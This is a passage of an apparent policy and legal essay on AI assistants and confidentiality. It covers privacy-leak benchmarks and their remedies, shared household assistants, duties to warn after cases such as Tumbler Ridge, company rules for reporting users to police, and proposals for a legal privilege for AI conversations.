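The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to protect privacy, but the effect varies. Staab and colleagues told three models to preserve the user's privacy. The share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and it fell for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti and colleagues had more success with GPT-5.5. An instruction to include only necessary information cut its leaks from 49.0% to 24.5%, while useful answers fell only slightly, from 82.0% to 80.4%. A stricter instruction to include the absolute minimum cut leaks to 9.3%, but it also reduced useful answers to 65.8%. Instructions may work better in *MuPPET* because the model only has to answer a single question, whereas Staab's agents have to search an inbox and decide what to do with what they find.

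Developers can also train a model on the norms of information sharing. Guangchen Lan and colleagues did this in 2025 with about 700 invented examples, rewarding models for including the information a task required and leaving out the rest. Leaks fell, including on the PrivacyLens benchmark, and the models stayed about as useful. What a model learns this way depends on whose norms the training uses. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), Sharma and colleagues describe training agents on people's judgements of the agents' responses, which seems a better basis than another model's guesses about what people want.

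Filters control what reaches the model. *GateMem* compared two systems that fetched a few relevant memories for GPT-5.4, one of which took account of who was asking. At the clinic, this filter reduced violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions answered correctly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. Giving the model the whole history protected secrets about as well as the filter and was far more useful. At the office, the violation rate was 19.9% with the filter and 33.9% with the whole history, and the filter reduced usefulness less.

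A stricter approach is to keep separate memories for separate audiences. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes an audience boundary that applies before the model receives any memories. This is the most dependable protection where the boundary is clear, because the model can't repeat a memory it never received. Sorting memories by subject, which *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) explores, seems less promising on its own. The financial aid office needs only some of a student's financial details, but sorting by subject would group them all together.

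Staab and colleagues built a remedy, also called *PrivacyFlow*, that adds a planning stage before the agent acts. The planner lists each piece of information the agent intends to share, its source and who would receive it. It considers what each recipient already knows and could work out. It can remove a detail, make it vaguer, block the action or ask the user. This reduced the number of tasks with a leak by between 53% and 80%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81.7% of sequences without a leak, up from 51.6%.

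The planner made Gemini 3.8 Flash take almost four times as long. It also left some tasks unfinished, especially with DeepSeek V3.2, whose average usefulness fell from 0.90 to 0.72. Most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's new failures came in tasks where it leaked nothing with or without the planner, and they often happened because the plan left out a detail the task needed. Better planning might therefore recover some of the lost usefulness without reducing privacy.

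Asking the user first appears to work best, at least in tests with a simulated user. Erickson would require explicit permission before an assistant tells a third party anything, except in extraordinary circumstances. When Staab and colleagues counted user-approved disclosures as acceptable, GPT-5.4 passed 98.2% of sequences, up from 69.9%. But it had asked the user on 89.4% of its tasks, and the simulated user, another AI model, approved most plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on about a quarter of its tasks and rose from 67.8% to 79.9%.

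Real users would probably stop reading permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully, and one said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". A user also can't consent for somebody else. If a user's inbox contains news of a friend's miscarriage, the user's approval doesn't make it acceptable for the agent to mention it. An assistant should ask only about disclosures that are both sensitive and uncertain, and leave out other people's secrets without asking.

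### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts safety and ethics, including honesty, ahead of helpfulness. It lists individual privacy among the values Claude should weigh. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can ask it to withhold information, including their own instructions, but it should basically never lie, even to spare someone's feelings. Operators can't direct it to take illegal action against users, such as collecting their data without authorisation.

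OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) sets out a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Under the spec, the model should not give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and should keep developers' instructions confidential unless the developers allow disclosure. By default, it should not mislead users by making false statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, and the test results for both companies' models suggest that written principles don't reliably prevent leaks.

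### When two people confide in one assistant

Suppose a married couple share a household assistant. The wife tells it that she has applied for a job in another city and asks it not to mention this yet. A week later, her husband asks the assistant whether there is any reason not to sign a two-year lease on a shop nearby.

If the assistant tells the husband about the job, it betrays her confidence. If it says it knows of no reason, it lies to him. If it says it can't discuss the matter, he learns that there is something to discuss. Staying silent may also conflict with OpenAI's rule about withholding important information, because he could commit to two years' rent.

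*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats such conflicts as choosing the action *a* that maximises Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*), subject to rules about what the assistant may share. *U*ᵢ measures how well the action serves person *i*, including their privacy, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that person receives. The formula describes the disagreement precisely, but someone still has to decide how much the wife's secret weighs against the husband's rent. The paper's tests fix the weights and rules in advance.

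One solution is for the assistant to reply that it never discusses what one member of the household has told it in private. This is honest, and it gives nothing away if the assistant says the same thing when there is no secret. If it made even one exception, such as confirming that the wife has no plans for March, later refusals would suggest that there was a secret. The husband still gets no warning, but he knows that he should ask his wife.

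A lawyer who represents two people jointly normally warns them at the start that neither can expect her to keep relevant information from the other. An assistant could adopt the same rule, and the wife would then know not to tell it about the job. The assistant would have to warn her before she confides in it, and a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

Separate memories are the better default for a household. The assistant that talks to the husband would have no record of the job application, so it could truthfully say it knew of no reason to wait. The couple could still choose to share a calendar or a shopping list. They would lose some convenience, but current models don't protect private information reliably enough to justify pooling everything. In *GateMem*'s households, GPT-5.4 with the full history mishandled 16.8% of the questions whose answers it should have restricted.

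Separate memories also need separate access. If the husband set up the account and can open its history, he can read about the job application even if the assistant never mentions it.

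## When may a confidence told to an AI be broken?

A household assistant should keep a job application secret, but few people would want it to keep quiet about a plan to kill someone. Therapists faced this problem long before AI providers did. The leading American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976.

### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect

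In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly, then let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

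Her parents sued. The court held that a therapist who realises, or should realise by the standards of the profession, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The psychologist had already broken Poddar's confidence by calling the police, so the case was mainly about whom to tell.

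The court acknowledged that therapists can't reliably predict violence, and required only reasonable professional care. Justice Clark dissented because he thought patients would avoid treatment or hold back, and therapists who feared lawsuits would send too many people to hospital.

California's legislature later narrowed the duty. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Most states have a version of the rule, but some permit therapists to disclose a threat without requiring them to. The Texas Supreme Court refused in 1999 to impose a duty to warn.

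There is little good evidence on whether duties to warn save lives. The economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across US states as they adopted mandatory duties at different times, and estimated in 2014 that these laws increased homicides by about 5%. They might do so by leading patients with violent thoughts to avoid therapy, or therapists to avoid those patients, but this seems unlikely to explain 5% of all homicides, because most killers were probably not considering therapy. There is also some evidence that patients hide things from clinicians for fear of coercive intervention, from interviews cited by Cheon and colleagues, but those patients were hiding suicidal thoughts and were a danger to themselves rather than to others.

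### Tumbler Ridge and Florida

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. Owen and Hayes (2026) report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT conversations several times the previous June, and that employees had debated whether to tell Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

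After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. A ban does little to protect the public if the user can open another. But nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, and the campus police in Berkeley had questioned Poddar and released him.

Anthropic made the opposite choice in September 2026. A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office and, the next day, that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages and human reviewers reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she said she used AI like a "diary".

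Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. She faces up to 15 years in prison, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Downing (2026) notes in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* that her conversation was at least the third of its kind to reach police since August.

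In both cases software flagged the conversation and people reviewed it, but the companies then responded differently. The Florida messages named a target and mentioned a weapon, whereas OpenAI said it had seen no imminent plan in Van Rootselaar's messages.

### How OpenAI and Canada responded

By 26 February 2026, the date of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for contacting police. It could now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user had not mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June if it discovered the account today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

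Adopting new criteria does not reopen the cases of people whom reviewers cleared under the old ones. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, notes that talks between Solomon and OpenAI reportedly also covered having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. The company would then no longer make the decision alone, but more strangers would read the conversations.

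BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that ministers left their first meeting with OpenAI disappointed and that the justice minister threatened legislation. The government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). To Do Canada adds that companies would have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting crises.

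Pressure grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026), and Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety that fall (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). A parliamentary committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings on the bill, starting in mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). The minister responsible for the bill cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the committee (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

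Critics worry about the bill's effect on users who are not dangerous. An opinion piece in the Epoch Times argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would distort companies' incentives as intermediaries between users and police. This concern is reasonable, because a company that risks a large fine for staying silent and nothing for a needless report will probably report too much.

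### What companies disclose about reports to police

Users who want to know when a company might report them have to rely on its published documents. In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 such documents from six US companies to study proactive referral, in which a company reports a private conversation to the authorities on its own initiative rather than in response to a warrant or an emergency request.

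Cheon and colleagues divide the process that can take a conversation from the user to the courts into five stages. The user writes, software flags the conversation, an employee reads it, the police receive it, and prosecutors or courts may then use it. Each stage needs its own justification because it changes who has the information or why they have it. Cheon and colleagues propose eight criteria.

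| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgement | Does a person decide from facts in the conversation, and does the company publish the deciding factors? | Required |
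| Recipient | Do police receive only cases of danger to others, and not self-harm? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company hand over only what is necessary, and disclose what types of information that includes? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user for it? | Recommended |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedure, and tell the user about a report once the danger has passed? | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

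Cheon and colleagues propose that a company may depart from a presumptive criterion only under a narrow exception that it has published in advance. No law imposes their criteria on AI companies. The researchers drew several criteria from the HIPAA rule, the Stored Communications Act and California's rules for therapists, and added others themselves, such as human review before every report.

Under this proposal, a company would report someone who intends to stab a particular person tonight with a knife he has, but not someone who vents "I want to kill them" with no sign of a plan. The exception also covers someone who has bought a gun for an attack but hasn't chosen a date or place, if a human reviewer confirms that he intends to attack and could realistically do it. On the reported facts, Anthropic could probably have justified its report in Florida, because the woman named a target and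 mentioned a gun.

Three authors independently compared the companies' documents with every criterion except later use, which is up to the state. All three agreed on 40 of the 48 judgements. They then changed their rule for conflicting documents, repeated the seven judgements this affected, and agreed on 41 of the 48. Agreement was high partly because it is easy to see when a document doesn't mention something. For example, all three agreed that none of the six companies promised to tell users after a report. On severity, minimal information and advance notice, they agreed on only 11 of 18 judgements.

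| Company | When it may disclose a conversation | Who decides | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | When there is an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, under its safety notice; its privacy policy is broader | Trained staff | Personal information, including how the person used its services |
| Anthropic | To prevent serious harm to people or property; its terms also reserve "sole discretion" | Doesn't specify | Prompts, outputs and actions, with no stated limit |
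| Microsoft | In emergencies involving death or serious injury, or after crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | Doesn't specify | "Limited information", which may include content |
| Meta | In seven listed situations, including emergencies, fraud and protecting its own property | Doesn't specify | Doesn't specify |
| xAI | To protect anyone's personal safety, or rights and property | Doesn't specify | Prompts and outputs |
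| Google | To protect the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Doesn't specify | "Personal information" |

xAI and Google don't mention police or other authorities as recipients in these provisions, only that they may disclose information to others.

OpenAI does best, but its ranking depends on which of two documents takes priority, and the evaluators changed their rule on this. OpenAI's April 2026 safety notice limits reports to planned violence, while its September privacy policy still allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property. The evaluators first gave priority to the privacy policy and later to the safety notice. OpenAI could settle this by stating which document prevails. Under either reading, no company requires an identifiable target before reporting or discloses which facts lead to a report.

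The documents also don't show what companies do in practice. Investigators in Florida described a human review team at Anthropic, although the company doesn't promise in its documents that a person will decide. Without figures on how many reports companies make and how many are mistaken, outsiders can't check whether the written criteria have any effect.

### Lior's case for a narrow duty to warn

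US federal law allows companies to report emergencies but generally doesn't require it, except for child sexual abuse material. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Anat Lior (2026), a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a duty to protect or warn, arguing that it would clarify the law on AI companies' liability. A later article by Lior (2026) limits the duty to cases where an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it. The duty could begin with the most serious and credible threats.

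Courts could then ask whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough about it. They would have less need to decide whether a chatbot is a product, a service or a form of media, a question that complicates current lawsuits. The proposal fits Tumbler Ridge well, because OpenAI's staff had already read the conversations. Companies would have to act properly when they believe they have found a dangerous user, but they would not have to search for such users.

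Comparing chatbots to therapists makes it harder for companies to defend absolute secrecy. OpenAI's chief executive has compared chatbot conversations with therapy, but the law professor Ryan Calo points out in Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) that therapists' confidentiality doesn't necessarily hold when harm is pending.

But the duty in *Tarasoff* came from a treating relationship, which AI companies don't have with their users. A therapist knows the patient's history, can ask what he meant, and can see him more often or arrange hospital care. A reviewer at an AI company reads a transcript from a stranger who may be writing a novel. She may have months of messages, more than a therapist's notes contain, but she usually can't check her interpretation by talking to the user.

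A therapist's duty to protect is an exception to a duty of confidentiality, but AI companies owe no such duty of confidentiality. If a legislature imposed only the duty to warn, companies would have to disclose some conversations without having to keep the others confidential. Lior's proposal would make a company liable only after a human review, so the company could reduce its risk by reviewing fewer conversations. A legislature that adopted her proposal would therefore also need to set standards for review.

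### How many harmless users a detector would flag

False alarms are the most serious practical objection to the duty. People who plan mass violence are so rare that even an accurate detector will flag mostly people who aren't planning any. O'Leary mentions "hundreds of millions of users" of OpenAI's products. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and one in a million of them, or 500 people, is planning serious violence in a given month. If the detector catches 99% of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 495 people who are planning violence and about 500,000 who aren't.

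The detector would flag 495 dangerous users and about 500,000 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged user is dangerous is about 0.1%. In general, this chance is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous users the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless users it flags.

Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and recognise 90% of the dangerous ones, about 5,000 harmless people and 446 dangerous ones remain. Police would still visit about 11 harmless people for every dangerous one, and the company would miss 54 of the original 500 dangerous users. At five minutes per case, the reviews would take about 260 full-time reviewers. The assumed accuracy rates are generous, because a short story that the software wrongly flags might fool a person too.

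These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on how common dangerous users are. If they were ten times as common, nearly half the reports would be correct. Companies can raise their thresholds to make fewer false reports, but then they miss more attacks. OpenAI's looser criteria make the opposite trade-off.

Some people would accept 11 unnecessary visits to prevent one massacre. But a visit from armed officers can go badly wrong, and many people whom the reviewers correctly identify would never have carried out their plans. Too many reports can also make the important ones harder to find. Cheon and colleagues cite a study of the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, which documented poor-quality reports and overloaded investigators.

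People who are never flagged may also become more guarded. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, as did searches for terms that people thought might attract the government's attention. Cheon and colleagues note that this evidence applies to chatbots only by analogy. Still, someone frightened by his own violent thoughts has more to lose by keeping quiet than someone who avoids an encyclopedia article, and the people around him may too.

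### Threats written to nobody

The woman in Florida says she was using Claude as a diary. A threat normally reaches someone and frightens them, which is one reason the law punishes it even if the speaker never meant to act. But someone who writes the same words to a chatbot may expect nobody to see them.

Florida's law covers threats that a person sends or posts in a way that allows someone else to view them. Prosecutors could argue that her messages meet this test because Anthropic's reviewers were able to view them, and did. On that argument, a private note became a crime because the company monitored it. But the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors in a threats case must show that the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as threatening violence. This would be hard to show for someone who thought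 she was writing only for herself.

These points don't make Anthropic's report wrong, because the police needed to find out whether she was dangerous, regardless of whether her words were good evidence of a crime. Cheon and colleagues would require a separate judicial review before prosecutors could punish a user for the conversation itself. The judge could consider whether the company's report met the criteria and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules.

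They model this on a federal law that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. The precedent seems sensible because that law is also meant to keep people from avoiding help. The state would still have ways to prevent violence. In Florida, for example, police can ask a civil court to temporarily remove a dangerous person's guns, even without a criminal conviction.

### Self-harm and alerts to people who can help

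Suicidal users need a different response. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior describes Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who killed himself in October 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gavalas had formed a romantic attachment to Google's Gemini and that Google had flagged his account 38 times in five weeks. If Google did flag the account that often, it had ample warning. But there was no third person to protect, and it isn't obvious that the police were the right people to call.

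Suicide is not a crime in most countries, and a police visit can lead to a confrontation or an unnecessary stay in hospital. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. The other five companies in the study by Cheon and colleagues don't rule out doing so. Cheon and colleagues recommend sending these cases to crisis support or emergency services instead of the police. This is difficult in parts of the United States where the police are the emergency service that responds. If someone has taken an overdose and nobody else can reach her, a company should probably call the police anyway.

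Most cases are less urgent, and a company can alert someone who is not an official. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, lets ChatGPT users choose in advance a person for the company to notify. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims for this to usually happen within an hour. Any alert leaves out the conversation and tells the contact only that they should get in touch.

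In July, Meta announced alerts to parents when teenagers show signs of distress in conversations with its AI. It planned to have people review every flagged conversation first, but said it would err on the side of alerting parents if the teenager's intent was unclear. Many parents would want these alerts, but the teenager hasn't chosen who receives them, and for some teenagers a parent is the cause of the distress. A child who writes that she wants to die because her father hits her needs help from someone other than him.

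Alerts to a chosen friend can reasonably have a lower threshold than reports to police, because a mistaken alert usually leads to an awkward phone call instead of an arrest. These alerts don't replace police reports when a user threatens someone else. A friend who can sit with a suicidal person may be unable to stop someone who is armed, and asking him to try could put him in danger. When a user threatens both his family and himself, Cheon and colleagues would have the company tell the police about the danger to the family and refer the user to crisis support for the risk of suicide.

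## Should the law give AI conversations a privilege, or their providers a duty?

AI providers owe their users no duty of confidentiality. Lawmakers could create one, or they could give users a privilege that keeps AI conversations out of court.

Suppose a mother in a custody dispute tells a consumer chatbot that she used cocaine for a few months three years ago. She asks whether a judge will hold it against her, and adds that the dispute has made her afraid of starting again. The father's lawyer then demands her chatbot history. A privilege would let her withhold the conversation but not the fact that she used cocaine, because the lawyer could still ask her about that under oath. Without the history, though, he would not know to ask about her fear of relapse, which might do her more harm than the old drug use.

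### Altman's argument and Arizona's bill

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known supporter of an AI privilege. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, he argues that conversations with AI need the same level of protection that society already gives to what people tell doctors and lawyers. He had raised the idea publicly in June 2025, as Roth and Wexler note in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*. A court had ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats a few weeks earlier, so the company had its own reasons to want a privilege. The larger problem with his comparison is that doctors and lawyers accept enforceable duties to the people who confide in them, and a privilege alone would not impose any on OpenAI.

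Arizona came close to testing such a privilege with HB 2410, the Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (2026). The single-sentence bill would have made a conversation with an AI privileged whenever the user could have claimed a privilege for asking a human professional the same question. Its sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican and a lawyer, argued that people get good advice only if they can admit what they may have done wrong. He wanted courts to work out the details because he thought a part-time legislature could not keep up with AI, according to Sievers (2026) in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*.

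The House passed the bill 53 to 4 on 23 February 2026 (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee held the bill on 11 March without voting on it, and it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

Arizona recognises privileges for conversations with lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals. Under HB 2410, the mother could have claimed the lawyer privilege for her question about the judge and perhaps the behavioural health privilege for her fear of relapse. But she never decided which professional the AI was replacing, and her admission about cocaine was relevant to both. If she had been describing a bad year rather than seeking advice, she might have had no privilege. A judge would probably have had to read the conversation to decide which privilege, if any, applied.

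An AI privilege would presumably have had the same exceptions as the human one. In some states, a parent who seeks custody puts her own mental health at issue and can lose the therapist privilege. The passage about relapse might therefore have been less protected than the question about the judge, though she would probably have minded disclosure of the relapse passage more.

HB 2410 also placed no limits on the provider, which could still have read the conversation, trained on it or sold it. Because it was a state bill, it would have helped in Arizona's family courts but not in a federal prosecution like Bradley Heppner's.

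### Robbins's objections and Swire's narrower version

Robbins opposes any general AI privilege because he thinks the law protects relationships, not the tasks professionals perform. A calculator does some of an accountant's work, but nobody wants a privilege for calculators. He also notes that a private diary is not privileged. If the mother had written about the cocaine in a notebook, the father's lawyer could have asked for it, and Robbins sees no reason to protect the same words just because she typed them into a commercial product.

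His practical objections concern abuse and the burden on courts. People could enter damaging material into a chatbot to make it privileged. Providers could offer a "legal mode" or "therapy mode", but users could switch it on just to hide things, and courts would have to decide what billions of mixed conversations were really for.

The risk of abuse is manageable. Courts already hold that sending an old document to a lawyer does not protect it, and they could apply the same rule to chatbots. The comparison to a diary is a better argument, but it is incomplete, because the mother wrote to the chatbot to get an answer and told it everything for much the same reasons a client tells a lawyer.

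Robbins would protect her with privacy statutes instead. For sensitive uses such as mental health support, he proposes short retention periods, limits on what providers do with conversations, independent audits, and disclosure only under a judge's supervision. The judge in the custody case could read the chat privately and release only what bears on the child's safety.

In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire says a privilege would be worth exploring if a chatbot clearly announced that it was going to act as a lawyer or doctor. The mother would then know whether she was protected before she typed anything, and the judge would have much less sorting to do. She would still be unprotected if she used a general-purpose chatbot that made no announcement.

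Swire's idea conflicts with other laws, because many legislators want to forbid chatbots from making such announcements. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists proposals in Hawaii and Virginia to ban companies from presenting AI as a licensed professional. States also prohibit practising law without a licence, and few have updated their guidelines to address chatbots, according to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026). Some form of licensing would therefore have to come first. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) discusses a limited licence for tasks such as filling in court forms, but considers it premature.

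Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, suggested to Quartz that protection might extend to vetted systems that licensed professionals supervise. This seems the most workable version of Swire's idea, because the supervising professional could lose their licence. But these systems would cost more than a free chatbot, so they would be least available to people who use chatbots because they can't afford a professional.

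### Wigmore's four conditions

John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar whose early twentieth-century treatise shaped the law of evidence, thought courts should recognise a privilege only if it met four conditions:

1. The person spoke in the confidence that nobody would disclose what they said.
2. Confidentiality is essential to the relationship.
3. The community believes it should foster the relationship.
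4. Disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result.

Conversations with consumer chatbots do not clearly meet the first two. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, users on average doubted that their chats would stay private, yet many had discussed their health and finances. Some users, perhaps including the mother, do expect confidentiality, but it can hardly be essential to a service that hundreds of millions of people use without it.

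Opinion is divided on the third condition. Arizona's House wanted to protect people who seek advice from AI, while Illinois and Nevada passed laws in 2025 regulating AI use in mental health care, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

The fourth depends on what the conversation contains. A judge learns little about how the mother looks after her child now from cocaine use that ended three years ago, and can order a drug test or hear from people who see them together. If she had written that she was using cocaine while alone with the child, a rule that protects all such conversations would still keep this one out of court, which could put the child in danger.

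In *M. (A.) v. Ryan*, the Supreme Court of Canada used Wigmore's conditions to decide whether particular therapy records were privileged. A Canadian judge could apply the same conditions to a chatbot conversation without a new statute. The disadvantage, which the US Supreme Court recognized in *Jaffee*, is that a user could not know in advance whether her words were protected.

### Do privileges change what people disclose?

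Wigmore's second condition raises the question of whether a privilege makes people speak more frankly, which researchers have rarely tested. A privilege can have that effect only on people who know it exists. In 1982 the law professor Daniel Shuman and the psychiatrist Myron Weiner published a study of psychotherapy in Texas, which had recently adopted a privilege. They found that patients generally knew little about it and relied more on their therapists' ethics.

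Daniel Taube and Amiram Elwork reported in 1990 that explaining the limits of confidentiality did lead some patients to disclose less. The effect depended on how well patients understood the limits and how much they had to lose. Both studies are old and concern human therapists, but together they suggest that an AI privilege would make little difference to most users and a large one to a few, such as a mother whose lawyer has just warned her about her chat history.

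On one common justification for privileges, described by Roth and Wexler, a privilege deprives courts of little evidence if the client would have kept quiet without it. But people already tell chatbots a great deal without a privilege, so a new one would stop courts from using many statements that people would have made anyway.

Under another theory, based on dignity, someone in legal trouble should be able to talk privately to at least one person on their side, whether or not the law makes them more candid. The mother needs that regardless of what any survey finds. A commercial chatbot meets this need poorly as long as its provider can use what she writes for its own purposes.

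### Who would hold the privilege?

An AI privilege would presumably belong to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client. The International Center for Law & Economics asks whether the provider should only preserve the records or should also be allowed or required to assert the privilege for the user. If the father's lawyer subpoenaed the provider instead of the mother, she might not find out in time to object, which is a good reason to let the provider object for her.

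That power could also protect the provider from lawsuits by its users' victims. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the families of people Jesse Van Rootselaar killed are using her ChatGPT logs as evidence against OpenAI. She is dead, and the US Supreme Court held in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998) that attorney-client privilege survives the client's death. If a similar rule had covered any of her chats, OpenAI could have invoked her privilege to keep the families from seeing ChatGPT's responses to her. An exception for people planning crimes would probably have given the families access to some of those chats, but only after more litigation.

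Robbins thinks an AI privilege would mainly protect providers and would also keep regulators from examining how the systems behave. A legislature could prevent much of this by barring a provider from asserting the privilege in any case about its own conduct. Users suing a provider could waive the privilege themselves. If other people sued, a judge could remove names and private details before giving them the logs. HB 2410 had none of these rules.

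The provider's access to the chats is just as hard to defend. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that it makes little sense to keep a conversation from a court while the company examines it for training or advertising. If the mother's chats were privileged, the provider's access would therefore also need to be restricted, either by law or by a system that prevents it from reading them.

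### Using the protections that already exist

Roth and Wexler think courts should apply the existing privilege properly before anyone creates a new one. Courts would ask, as they do with interpreters and accountants, whether a chatbot conversation was necessary for a client to get legal help, even if he chose to use the chatbot on his own. On this view, Judge Rakoff should not have rejected Heppner's claim simply because Claude is not a lawyer, though they accept that Heppner might still have lost.

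If the mother has a lawyer, she could argue that she used the chatbot to turn three confused years into a timeline her lawyer could follow. A supporting statement from the lawyer would help. But she couldn't expect protection every time she asked for a second opinion on her lawyer's advice. Roth and Wexler don't think a provider's use of chats for training should necessarily defeat her claim, because the legal test is whether she took reasonable steps to keep the conversation confidential.

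They also argue that a chatbot may be necessary when an overworked lawyer lacks the time to do the job properly. This would help many poor clients, but it goes beyond the precedents, which mostly concern helpers who had a skill the lawyer lacked.

A mother with no lawyer can't use this argument, because there is no legal service for the chatbot to assist. She would have to rely on work-product protection. Vyas cites an estimate that 92% of low-income Americans' substantial civil legal needs go unmet, and wants courts to protect both what self-represented people type about their legal strategy and the chatbot's answers. Courts could sort the chats by colour at the start of a case and perhaps send mixed or difficult ones to a judge. Several of the courts that followed *Warner* have already moved in this direction, so this approach would require less new law than a privilege.

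Vyas suggests that, as a last resort, judges exclude from evidence any chats that would be unfairly prejudicial. By then the other side has read them and can use them to press for a better settlement. The problem is worse in custody cases, because the judge who excludes the chats usually also decides where the child will live.

Work-product protection would probably cover the mother's question about the judge, because the dispute had already begun. It probably wouldn't cover anything she told the chatbot before she expected a dispute, or her fear of relapse, which had more to do with her health than her case.

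### Duties of loyalty

Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that the law treat some digital companies as "information fiduciaries". People depend on these companies, much as patients depend on doctors, and can't see what the companies do with their personal data. The companies would therefore owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though Balkin expected these duties to be narrower than a doctor's.

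Balkin was partly answering a constitutional objection. American companies can argue that restrictions on using or selling data violate their freedom of speech. He replied that the law has long barred doctors and lawyers from revealing what patients and clients tell them, and that courts don't regard this as censorship.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea in a 2021 article on loyalty. They would prohibit companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. A chatbot that drew out the mother's worries only to keep her talking could breach this duty even if nobody else read what she said.

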